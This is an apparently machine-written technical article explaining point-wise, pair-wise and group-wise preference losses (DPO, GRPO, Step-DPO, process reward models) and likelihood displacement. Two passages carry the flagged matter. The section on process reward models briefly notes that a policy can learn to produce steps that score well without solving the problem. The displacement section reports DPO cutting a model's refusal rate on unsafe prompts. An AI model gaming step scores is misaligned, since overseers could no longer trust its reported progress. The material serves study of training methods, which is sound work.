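# Pair-wise, group-wise and list-wise feedback for training language models to reason

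## How feedback on answers becomes a training signal

A large language model acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict the next word in a large body of text. Its developers then train it further on judgements of its answers, a stage called post-training. The methods for training a model on such judgements are called preference learning. For several years the usual judgement was a comparison, in which a person or another model marked the better of two answers to the same prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used comparisons to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time.

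Practice has developed differently in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check whether an answer is right and a model can attempt the same problem many times with modest compute. Many researchers now train on the whole set of attempts together. Some of them argue that a set contains information that single scores and pairs leave out, and that models trained on it reason better. Judging that argument requires knowing fairly precisely how a score, a pair and a set each change a model's probabilities.

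### Policies, rewards and checkers

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. A policy π is a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model produces a response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and it assigns each token a probability given the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response, so the logarithm is a sum:

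$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the same kind of sum as the objective of ordinary pre-training, where the text comes from a corpus. In preference learning the text is a response, and training raises the sum for some responses and lowers it for others. A 300-token solution whose every token has probability 0.95 has a log-probability of about −15.4, or roughly one chance in five million. Because the probabilities of whole responses are so small, the methods below work with differences between log-probabilities and rarely use the probabilities themselves.

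Developers also keep a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The quantity $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is positive if training has made a response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. Its average over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Penalizing this divergence discourages the policy from producing strange text that happens to score well.

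The scores come from either a reward model or an outcome checker. A *reward model* is a second neural network, usually a language model with its last layer replaced, that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. It is trained on human judgements and picks up their inconsistencies. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. An *outcome checker* is a program that marks a response right (1) or wrong (0), for instance by comparing final answers or running tests. It is much more consistent than a person, but if it compares only final answers, it also marks lucky guesses as right.

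In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook on post-training, Lambert describes the simplest way to use a score. The training algorithm computes the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make a response more likely, then multiplies it by a number representing how good the response was. The response becomes more likely if that number is positive and less likely if it is negative. The methods differ mainly in how they calculate the number.

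### Eight solutions to one problem

Suppose a policy samples eight solutions, A to H, to the problem of counting the positive divisors of 360. Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, the answer is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. A, B and C end in 24. D and E multiply the exponents without first adding one to each, which gives 6. F and G list the divisors by hand but miss some, and end in 22 and 23. H uses the correct method but makes an arithmetic error in the last line, 4 × 3 × 2 = 20. An outcome checker gives A, B and C a 1 and the other five a 0.

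*Point-wise feedback* is a score or label given to one response on its own. In the example, this gives eight labels, none of which depends on the other solutions. *Pair-wise feedback* is a judgement that one of two responses to a prompt is better. Eight solutions make 28 pairs. In 15 of these, one solution is right and the other wrong; the remaining 13 are ties because the checker gives both solutions the same label. *Group-wise feedback* uses the whole set of candidates together, whether or not it ranks them. The group has $G$ candidates, of which $k$ are correct, so in the example $G = 8$ and $k = 3$. If the feedback ranks the candidates, it is *list-wise*. The checker cannot provide a full ranking because it gives D and H the same zero, whereas a teacher marking by hand would probably put H well above D.

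These terms can describe either the feedback collected or the *loss*, the function that training minimises, and the two need not match. The labelers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which is list-wise feedback. Ouyang and colleagues then broke each ranking into all its pairs, from 6 to 36, and trained the reward model with a pair-wise loss. They kept the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step. When they instead shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within one pass, because each response appeared in several highly correlated comparisons. The mismatch can also go the other way. GRPO scores each candidate against the mean and spread of its group's rewards, but those rewards can come from point-wise labels alone.

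Jiang and colleagues likewise treat the format of feedback separately from its later use. They regard comparisons and rankings as easy to collect but less informative than scores, because a comparison doesn't show how much better the better answer is. That trade-off changes when a checker is available, because the labels are then easy to collect and researchers build the pairs from them. All 15 right-wrong pairs in the example follow from eight zeros and ones, so any gain from a pair-wise or group-wise loss on this problem comes from using the same eight labels differently.

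### From comparisons to scores

Comparisons give an order, while training needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Suppose every response has a hidden positive strength, and that response $i$ beats response $j$ with probability $s_i / (s_i + s_j)$. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes from there to the form in common use by writing each strength as the exponential of a score, $s = e^{r}$. Dividing through by $e^{r_i}$ gives

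$$P(y_i \succ y_j \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points about 95%. To fit a reward model, one adjusts its parameters to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over the collected pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other.

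This formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding fifty points to the score of every answer to one prompt, and nothing to the answers to another, would not change the loss. Comparisons within prompts therefore do not make scores comparable across prompts. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this by shifting their reward model's scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

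Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that the model also assumes consistent preferences, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C, and that people often violate this. A checker causes a different problem. Solution A beats solution D every time, but no finite gap in scores gives a probability of exactly 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Raheja and Pochhi describe overfitting to such deterministic preferences as a known weakness of DPO. A variant, IPO, counters it by aiming for a fixed gap.

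### Deriving the DPO loss

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it takes two stages and a good deal of tuning. Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can go straight from pairs to the policy. Their method, DPO, starts from the objective that the two-stage approach already used, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model:

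$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big( r(x,y) \big) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The constant β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by taking the reference model and multiplying the probability of each response by the exponential of its reward over β:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

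Rearranging the objective gives $-\beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence in the first is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best policy. But nobody can compute π\* directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could give.

Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

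$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. Putting the policy in training in place of π\* leaves a loss made entirely of quantities that one can compute:

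$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \hat{r}(y_w) - \hat{r}(y_l) \big), \qquad \hat{r}(y) = \beta \big( \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big)$$

averaged over the pairs in the data. The quantity $\hat{r}$ works as an implicit reward, β times the amount by which the response's log-probability has risen since training began.

For the pair of A (right) and D (wrong), with β = 0.1, the loss starts at log 2, or 0.69, because the policy and the reference model are identical and both implicit rewards are zero. If training then raises the log-probability of A by 2 and lowers that of D by 3, the margin becomes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the loss drops to 0.47. The loss would also drop to 0.47 if the log-probability of A fell by 5 and that of D fell by 10.

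The gradient of the loss updates the model to make the preferred response more likely and the other response less likely. Each pair's update is scaled by a weight, which is the probability that the implicit rewards currently give to the wrong ordering of the pair. The weight starts at one half. It falls to 0.38 when the preferred response's implicit reward is higher by 0.5, and to under 0.02 when it is higher by 4, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model could degenerate.

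By comparison, KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is point-wise. It needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response, and it pushes that response's log-ratio to the reference model above or below a reference point shared across the training batch.

### Stored answers and fresh ones

It also matters when the answers are generated. In *offline* training, the model learns from a fixed, stored set of answers. The original DPO recipe is offline. It samples pairs of answers from the reference model, collects preferences between them and trains on the result. In *online* training, the current policy generates new answers during training, a checker or reward model scores them, and the next update uses the scored answers.

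For the divisor problem, an offline run would train on the same eight solutions on every pass. After a while the policy might stop multiplying exponents without adding one, but D and E, which contain that mistake, would still be in the data. The policy might also have started making a new mistake that none of the eight contains. An online run would draw eight new solutions from the current policy, and these would include the new mistake if it were at all common.

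Raheja and Pochhi give a theoretical version of this point. They report a theorem that offline contrastive methods such as DPO need data covering the responses of every policy, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering only those of the best policy. Pairs can also be used in online training. In iterative DPO, the researcher repeatedly samples new answers from the current policy, forms pairs from them and runs DPO again. Researchers can also train a model with a group-wise loss on a stored set of answers.

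### The claim and its premises

Song (2026), in the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, argues that point-wise and pair-wise feedback limit training when the goal shifts from conversation to reasoning, because of "their sparsity and lack of contextual normalization". Contextual normalisation here means expressing an answer's reward relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Song says that training on a set of candidate answers addresses both problems and gives denser signals. The survey cites no experiment for this argument, which combines four claims that could be true or false independently.

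The first claim is that pairs discard information. This is clearly true if a trainer picks one right and one wrong solution out of the eight and discards the other six. It is much less clear if the trainer uses all 15 right-wrong pairs, because those pairs are enough to recover every label the checker gave.

Song's next claim is that pairs do not place an answer in context. This seems right for a bare label, since solution A gets a 1 whether three of the eight attempts succeeded or seven did. The claim is harder to defend for DPO. The subtraction that removes $\log Z(x)$ already measures each answer against another answer to the same prompt, so a pair does provide some context, even if only from one other answer. But the pair of A and D is the same whether three or seven of the eight attempts succeeded, so it cannot show how rare success was.

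Candidate sets are also said to repair both faults. In more specific guidance for practitioners, Song writes that normalising rewards over more than two candidates steadies the gradients and reduces their variance compared with pairs. This claim concerns the loss, so one can test it by applying a pair-wise and a group-wise loss to the same answers.

Finally, the claim holds only if the repair is why models reason better. An early result from Ethayarajh and colleagues gives some reason for caution. They trained a model on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference data, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 39.0% before preference training and 40.0% after DPO. With KTO, on the same preferences split into single labels, it solved 53.5%, and it still solved 50.0% when KTO used only one answer from each pair. If missing comparisons were the main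 obstacle, KTO, the point-wise method, should have done worse than DPO. Most of the gap seems to come from a detail of the loss, because KTO's score fell eleven points, to 42.5%, when the researchers gave it the log-sigmoid curve that DPO uses and kept the number of answers per example the same. The data were mostly not mathematics and the model was small by present standards, so this hardly settles the matter for reasoning.

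The same attribution problem affects the comparison people most often have in mind, DPO against GRPO. Song's classification of 41 methods lists DPO as offline and pair-wise, and GRPO as online and group-wise. For mathematics and code, Song recommends sampling several fresh answers, scoring them with a compiler or ground-truth checker, and normalising the rewards within the group. A team that moves from stored preference pairs to this recipe changes the source of the answers, the source of the scores and the loss at once, so it could not tell which change caused a better result on a mathematics benchmark.

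## What sparse feedback means

Song calls single scores and pairs sparse, which can mean two things. Feedback is sparse across answers when, for example, a trainer has eight attempts at a problem but uses only one comparison between them. It is sparse within an answer when an attempt runs to thousands of tokens but gets only a single score for the whole. A method that fixes one kind of sparsity may leave the other unchanged.

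### Counting the information

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose the trainer keeps solutions A and D to the divisor problem and records which is better. This record has two possible results, so it holds at most 1 bit. Eight right-or-wrong labels have 2⁸ = 256 possible outcomes, so they hold at most 8 bits. A full ranking of eight solutions, with no ties, has 8! = 40,320 possible orders, so it holds at most log₂ 40,320, or about 15.3 bits.

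Three right and five wrong solutions form 3 × 5 = 15 right-wrong pairs, of which an ordinary DPO dataset would keep only one. All 15 together hold at most 8 bits, because they follow from the eight labels. Five pairs are enough to recover those labels, for example A over D, B over E, C over F, A over G and A over H. Every solution appears in at least one of these pairs, and with a right-or-wrong checker the winner of a pair is right and the loser wrong, so the other ten pairs follow from these five. Rankings have the same redundancy. A ranking of eight solutions yields 28 pairs, but if A beats B and B beats C, the result of A against C adds nothing.

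All these figures are upper limits, which real feedback reaches only if every outcome is equally likely and the judge makes no errors. If the policy solves a problem three times in eight, each label carries about 0.95 bits. If it solves the problem 95% of the time, each label carries 0.29 bits, and eight labels carry 2.3. If it always succeeds or always fails, the labels carry no information, however many solutions it samples. Errors in human judgement also reduce the information. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If each picked the better answer independently and with the same probability, that probability was about 84%, and one comparison carried about 0.36 bits about which answer was really better. A marker asked to rank D against E, which contain the same mistake, would mostly be guessing, so part of the 15.3 bits in a full ranking would be noise.

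Counting bits also ignores the text of the solutions. A DPO pair contains two complete solutions, and the update depends on every token in them. A trainer who keeps only A and D gives the policy no example of a hand-made list with missing divisors (F and G) or of a slip in the last line (H). Losing those examples may well matter more than losing the bits.

### From rankings to pairs

A pair-wise loss can use several pairs per prompt. In an early example, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings because this was a faster way to obtain comparisons, then trained their reward model on every pair from each ranking. A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairs and holds at most 4.6 bits, while a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs and holds at most 18.5 bits. Their loss averages over the pairs from each prompt, so prompts with more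 pairs do not get more weight. Keeping each prompt's pairs together prevented the overfitting that shuffling them had caused. It also took less compute, because the reward model processed each response only once.

Later open datasets often did the opposite. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 63,967 prompts and drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four responses in one request, which was meant to keep the scores consistent. *UltraFeedback* reports 340,025 comparison pairs. Four responses make six pairs per prompt, or 383,802 in total, and ties presumably account for the difference.

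In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) cut this to one pair per prompt to train a chat model with DPO. They took the response with the highest average score as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, instead of taking the worst, to add variety and make the task harder. This left about 64,000 pairs, less than a fifth of those available, and discarded the size of each score difference. Researchers still use this version. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), for example, describes a training set of 61,100 such pairs.

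One pair per prompt was enough to train a good chat model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr scored 7.34, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat scored 6.86. Tunstall and colleagues found Zephyr much weaker than the leading commercial models in mathematics and coding, but a small model trained on general conversation would probably have been weak there even if it had been trained on all six pairs per prompt.

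For mathematics, *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) kept many more pairs. It sampled 32 solutions to each problem, chose four right and four wrong ones, and trained on the 16 pairs between them. So sparsity across answers comes mostly from how people prepare data for DPO. A trainer can remove much of it while still training on pairs, and using all the pairs also makes the gradient less noisy.

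### One mark for a long solution

Suppose each of the eight solutions is 2,000 tokens long. The checker then gives at most 8 bits of feedback for 16,000 tokens. With 64 solutions, it gives at most 64 bits for 128,000 tokens, which is the same rate. A larger group gets more marks, but each mark still covers a whole solution.

DPO applies that mark equally to every token in a rejected solution, because its loss lowers each token's log-probability with the same weight. Solution H goes wrong only in its last multiplication, but its score of zero also counts against the correct steps before that. Song notes that applying a step-level loss to whole-answer labels is ill-posed without further approximations and, for multi-step problems, recommends verifiers that check each step. Song makes this recommendation separately from the survey's case for group-wise losses.

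A group provides some indirect evidence about individual steps. If A, B and C used the same method as H, then adding one to each exponent occurs in three right solutions and one wrong one, while multiplying the exponents without adding one occurs only in D and E, both wrong. The updates, summed over the group, would favour the correct method. But this works only when the same step recurs in several candidates, and it does not show which line of H is wrong. Few steps recur in a long proof where each attempt takes a different route. *TPO* (2024), which trains on ranked lists of answers, adds a separate reward for individual steps.

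### Comparing steps

A more direct remedy is to compare steps. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, began with solutions that ended in a wrong answer and had GPT-4 or a person find the first wrong step. They then returned the correct steps before it to the model and sampled new continuations. From a continuation that reached the right answer, they took the first step as the preferred one. For H, the shared beginning would run up to the multiplication, the rejected step would be "4 × 3 × 2 = 20", and the preferred step "4 × 3 × 2 = 24". The loss is the DPO loss with steps in place of responses:

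$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})} \right)$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the right and wrong versions of step $k$, and $s_{<k}$ stands for the correct steps before it. Those earlier steps appear only as context, so the loss does not penalise them. *GPO* (2025) shows that if both continuations come from the reference model and the preferred one has the better expected outcome, step-level DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning that weights each step by how much it improves the chance of success.

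The measured gains are small. The table gives accuracy on MATH, a test of 5,000 competition-style problems, for models that had already received supervised training in mathematics. Xu and colleagues trained their own DPO baseline and retested the model that Lai and colleagues had released.

| Model | Tested by | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | Lai and colleagues | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% | – |
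| Qwen2-7B | Lai and colleagues | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% | – |
| Qwen2-7B | Xu and colleagues | 53.9% | 20.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |

A score near 55% on 5,000 problems has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so Step-DPO's lead of 0.8 points over DPO on the smaller model is weak evidence by itself. Its lead of 1.6 points on the larger model is more convincing. The source of the preferred step also mattered. When GPT-4 wrote the corrections, the smaller model reached only 55.1%, losing most of its lead over DPO. The two DPO baselines differ by 35 points even though they start from the same model. Whatever went wrong in the second one, how a team sets up DPO can affect the score far more than whether it compares steps or solutions.

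*HiPO* (Kachroo, Caraeni and colleagues, 2026) divides answers more coarsely. It takes preference pairs from a mathematics question site and uses GPT-4.1 to rewrite every answer in three segments: a restatement of the question, the reasoning, and the final answer. The training loss is a weighted sum of four DPO losses, one for each segment and one for the whole answer. Each pair still contains only one judgement, because every segment inherits the preference for the whole answer. In a pair of A and H, the method would therefore prefer A's restatement of the problem to H's even if both were fine.

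The results are mixed. With most of the weight on the restatement and the reasoning, HiPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 76.2% to 90.1% on GSM8K, compared with 77.8% for DPO, and from 60.1% to 66.5% on MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH. The same weighting raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 81.8% to 85.5% on GSM8K, but the model scored a point lower than with DPO on MATH500, and its score on a set of competition problems fell from 7.3% to 0.7%. The DPO baseline used the original answers, whereas HiPO used GPT-4.1's rewritten ones. Some of Qwen's gain may therefore come from imitating GPT-4.1's tidier text, and the experiment does not separate this from the effect of the segments.

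### Process reward models

One can also score steps individually instead of pairing them. A *process reward model* takes a problem, the steps so far and the next step, and outputs a score for that step. An *outcome reward model* scores only the complete solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish between labels that record whether a step is correct and labels that estimate its value, which is the chance of reaching the right answer from there. A correct step can have a low value. For example, if a policy often makes mistakes in multiplication, a correct step just before a multiplication will have a low value.

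People can label steps by hand, but this is slow and needs expertise. The usual automatic method, Monte Carlo estimation, samples several continuations from a step and records the fraction that end in the right answer. For a single problem, scoring eight ten-step solutions with eight continuations per step takes 640 further samples, and each estimate is still rough, with a standard error of up to 0.18. Liu and colleagues describe a method called OmegaPRM, which looks for the first error by binary search, so a 16-step solution needs about four tests instead of sixteen.

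Xu and colleagues used much less computation. They sampled 32 solutions per problem and gave every step the final mark of its solution. This is wrong for H, whose good steps all get a zero. But similar steps get a one when they occur in right solutions, and a model trained on all of them learns something like the average. This worked surprisingly well. When they used the model's scores to pick the best of 15 solutions, accuracy on GSM8K was 85.3%, and sampling extra continuations to improve the labels changed the results by only about a point. So a large set of candidates can help to locate errors after all, but only if a second model pools the evidence across solutions.

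Full-Step-DPO uses these scores to weight the steps in the pair-wise loss. In a right solution, step $i$ with score $r_i$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\gamma r_i}$, so the loss raises the probability of the best steps most. In a wrong solution, the weight is proportional to $e^{-\gamma r_i}$, so the loss lowers the probability of the worst steps most. With γ = 0, all steps count equally, as in DPO. The method added 1.5 to 2.4 points on MATH and 1.0 to 3.7 on GSM8K across four starting models. It beat Step-DPO each time, but it also used 16 pairs per problem, so the advantage may come partly from the extra pairs rather than the denser feedback within each answer. A test of different γ values on one model gives cleaner evidence. Accuracy fell when γ was very low or very high, which suggests that the step weights themselves contributed.

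According to Liu and colleagues, process reward models, which score each step, often beat outcome reward models at picking the best of several finished solutions or guiding a search. Their advantage is less clear in online reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better. Step scores are noisier than outcome rewards, and a policy in training can learn to produce steps that score well without solving the problem.

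Whether a candidate set gives feedback on individual steps therefore depends on where its completions start. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses at least eight sampled completions to label each step in its Step-DPO baseline. Eight completions that start from the end of a step give evidence about that step, whereas eight that start from the prompt give scores for whole solutions. GRPO usually samples from the prompt and scores the results with an outcome checker. Song's promise of denser signals then holds across answers, where a trainer can also reduce sparsity by using more pairs. Feedback within each answer remains just as sparse unless the trainer branches from intermediate steps or adds a model that scores them.

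## Why pairs of similar solutions can lower the right answer's probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. It can fall because the right solution becomes likelier, but it can fall just as much when both solutions become less likely and the wrong one's probability shrinks by a larger factor. Suppose the divisor problem asks for the number alone, and the reference model answers 24 with probability 0.30, 6 with probability 0.30 and something else with probability 0.40. DPO training on a pair that prefers 24 to 6 then changes these probabilities to 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75. The log-ratio of 24 is log(0.20/0.30) = −0.41 and that of 6 is log(0.05/0.30) = −1.79. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.14, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.63. The policy is now four times as likely to answer 24 as 6, but its accuracy has fallen from 30% to 20%.

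Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect *likelihood displacement*, in which the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the preference loss. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. The example above is harmful because 24 is the only right answer. But a full solution can be written correctly in many ways, so a policy could make solution A less likely and still solve the problem more often.

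Under DPO, a preferred response that has started to lose probability tends to keep losing it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked the probabilities of preferred responses while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on summaries. Of the responses that had lost probability after the first pass through the data, 99.99% lost more in the second.

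### Shared text and entangled gradients

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when both probabilities fall. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the right solution's log-probability, meaning the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises it fastest, and let $g_l$ be the same for the wrong solution. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change by

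$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times β times the pair's weight. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ is large when a change that makes one solution likelier also makes the other likelier. Subtracting the second change from the first gives $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the gap cannot shrink. The right solution, however, becomes likelier only if the inner product is smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$.

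With $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$, $C = 0.1$ and an inner product of 3, the right solution's log-probability rises by 0.1 and the wrong one's falls by 0.6, as intended. With an inner product of 5, the right solution's falls by 0.1 and the wrong one's by 0.4. The gap still grows by 0.3, but the right solution loses about a tenth of its probability. With the norms swapped and the same inner product of 5, both solutions would become more likely. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence *gradient entanglement*. They found that the rejected response's gradient was often the larger one, so both probabilities fall more often than both rise.

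Shared text increases the inner product. Yuan and colleagues analysed two responses that differ in a single token in the middle. Before that token the contexts are identical, so the upward and downward pushes cancel. At the token itself, training makes the correct choice more likely, but the shared tokens after it can lower the right response's probability. Suppose solutions A and H both follow their last multiplication with the same closing phrase, and the model gives some word in it a probability of 0.9 after the correct "24" and 0.6 after the mistaken "20". The push on a token's *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, is proportional to one minus its probability. The downward push in H is therefore four times as large as the upward push in A (0.4 against 0.1). To the extent that the two contexts rely on the same parameters, the net effect is to make the word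 less likely in A too. A longer shared ending contains more such words, so it lowers A's probability further.

One test of this trained GPT-2 small, which is very small by current standards, on pairs that labelled a tweet's sentiment. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", training made the preferred response more likely. When both responses also included the word "sentiment", training made the preferred one less likely, and adding "sentiment based on my judgement" lowered its probability further. The responses were artificial, but only their shared ending changed between runs.

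Conversation data contain some overlap too. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found a positive inner product in 71.4% of the UltraFeedback pairs tested with Llama 3-8B. A positive inner product lowers the preferred response's probability only if it exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$.

### Similar hidden representations

Displacement can occur even when the two responses share no words. To predict each token, a language model computes a vector called a *hidden embedding* from the prompt and the text so far. Each possible token also has its own vector, and its logit is the inner product of the two. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models on one prompt at a time, with one-token responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

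In a simplified case with one dimension, "Yes" sits at +1 on a scale of agreement, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. Training for "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is +0.5, towards agreement. Each logit changes by the word's position times that movement, so "Yes" gains 0.5, while "No" loses 0.5 and "Never" loses 0.75. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both, which can lower the probability of "No". Yuan and colleagues' analysis of one-token responses predicts no such fall, probably because it holds the hidden embeddings fixed, while Razin and colleagues let training change them.

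For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_k h^w_k, \; \sum_k h^l_k \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^w_k \Big\|^2$$

Here $h^w_k$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred response, and $h^l_k$ is the same for the other response. The score has the same form as the gradient condition, an inner product minus a squared length, but computing it takes only one pass of the model over the data. The researchers sorted UltraFeedback pairs by this score, took five subsets of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each separately. Subsets with higher scores always showed larger drops in the probability of their preferred responses. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, barely predicted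 these drops. Shared wording therefore predicts displacement poorly in general data, though it may do better in mathematics, where two attempts often follow the same steps.

The most serious consequence appeared in safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, marked refusals as preferred, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model had picked the preferred one. DPO then trained the model to favour one refusal over a very similar one, much like "Never" and "No", and probability moved to compliant answers. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead. Adding a positive-likelihood term, which directly rewards the preferred response's probability,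 also raised it, but by less.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that filtering out similar pairs discards what the model could learn from them. Their method tries small random changes to the policy, checks whether each makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, and combines the results into an update. Discarding similar pairs is a particular problem in mathematics. A and H, which differ only in the last calculation, are a risky pair for DPO, but they also show where the mistake is better than any other pair in the set.

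### When the preference is certain

An outcome checker always prefers a right solution to a wrong one, which a Bradley-Terry model can represent only with an infinite gap between their scores. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ideal DPO policy must therefore give the wrong solution a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

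This removes the protection that β normally provides. If the right solution led by 3 points, the ideal policy would divide the odds of the wrong solution relative to the right one by $e^{3/\beta}$, which is about 20 for β = 1 and 2.7 for β = 3. With an infinite lead, the ideal policy gives the wrong solution zero probability, whatever the value of β. Real training stops long before that point, but lowering the probability of the wrong solution, including any correct steps it contains, always reduces the loss a little more.

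DPO gives a pair less weight as the gap between its two solutions grows. Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *As Simple as Fine-Tuning* that this safeguard fails on near-identical mathematical solutions. In their example, two solutions differ in one token, and the model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. The model clearly prefers the right solution, but the log-probabilities of the two solutions differ by only log 16, or 2.8. If the solutions started out equally likely and β = 0.1, the margin is 0.28, and the pair's weight has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.43. A larger β would reduce the weight sooner here, but it would stop training too early on pairs with less overlap.

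Mao and colleagues also trace the instability to the logarithm. The gradient on a token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so raising that probability from 0.05 to 0.8 shrinks this factor from 0.95 to 0.2, which slows learning. When training lowers the probability, each fall makes the next update stronger. This account does not depend on similarity between solutions, although similarity helps to explain why DPO only weakly restrains these updates in mathematics.

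### Adding a term for the right answer

Pal and colleagues noticed the problem early, in their 2024 paper *Smaug*. Preferred responses lost probability under DPO when the two texts in each pair differed by only a few edits. Their remedy, DPO-Positive or DPOP, subtracts a penalty inside the DPO loss whenever the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big( m - \lambda \max(0, -\rho_w) \big)$$

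Here $m$ is the DPO margin, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\rho_w$ is the preferred response's log-ratio to the reference model, which is negative when the response has become less likely.

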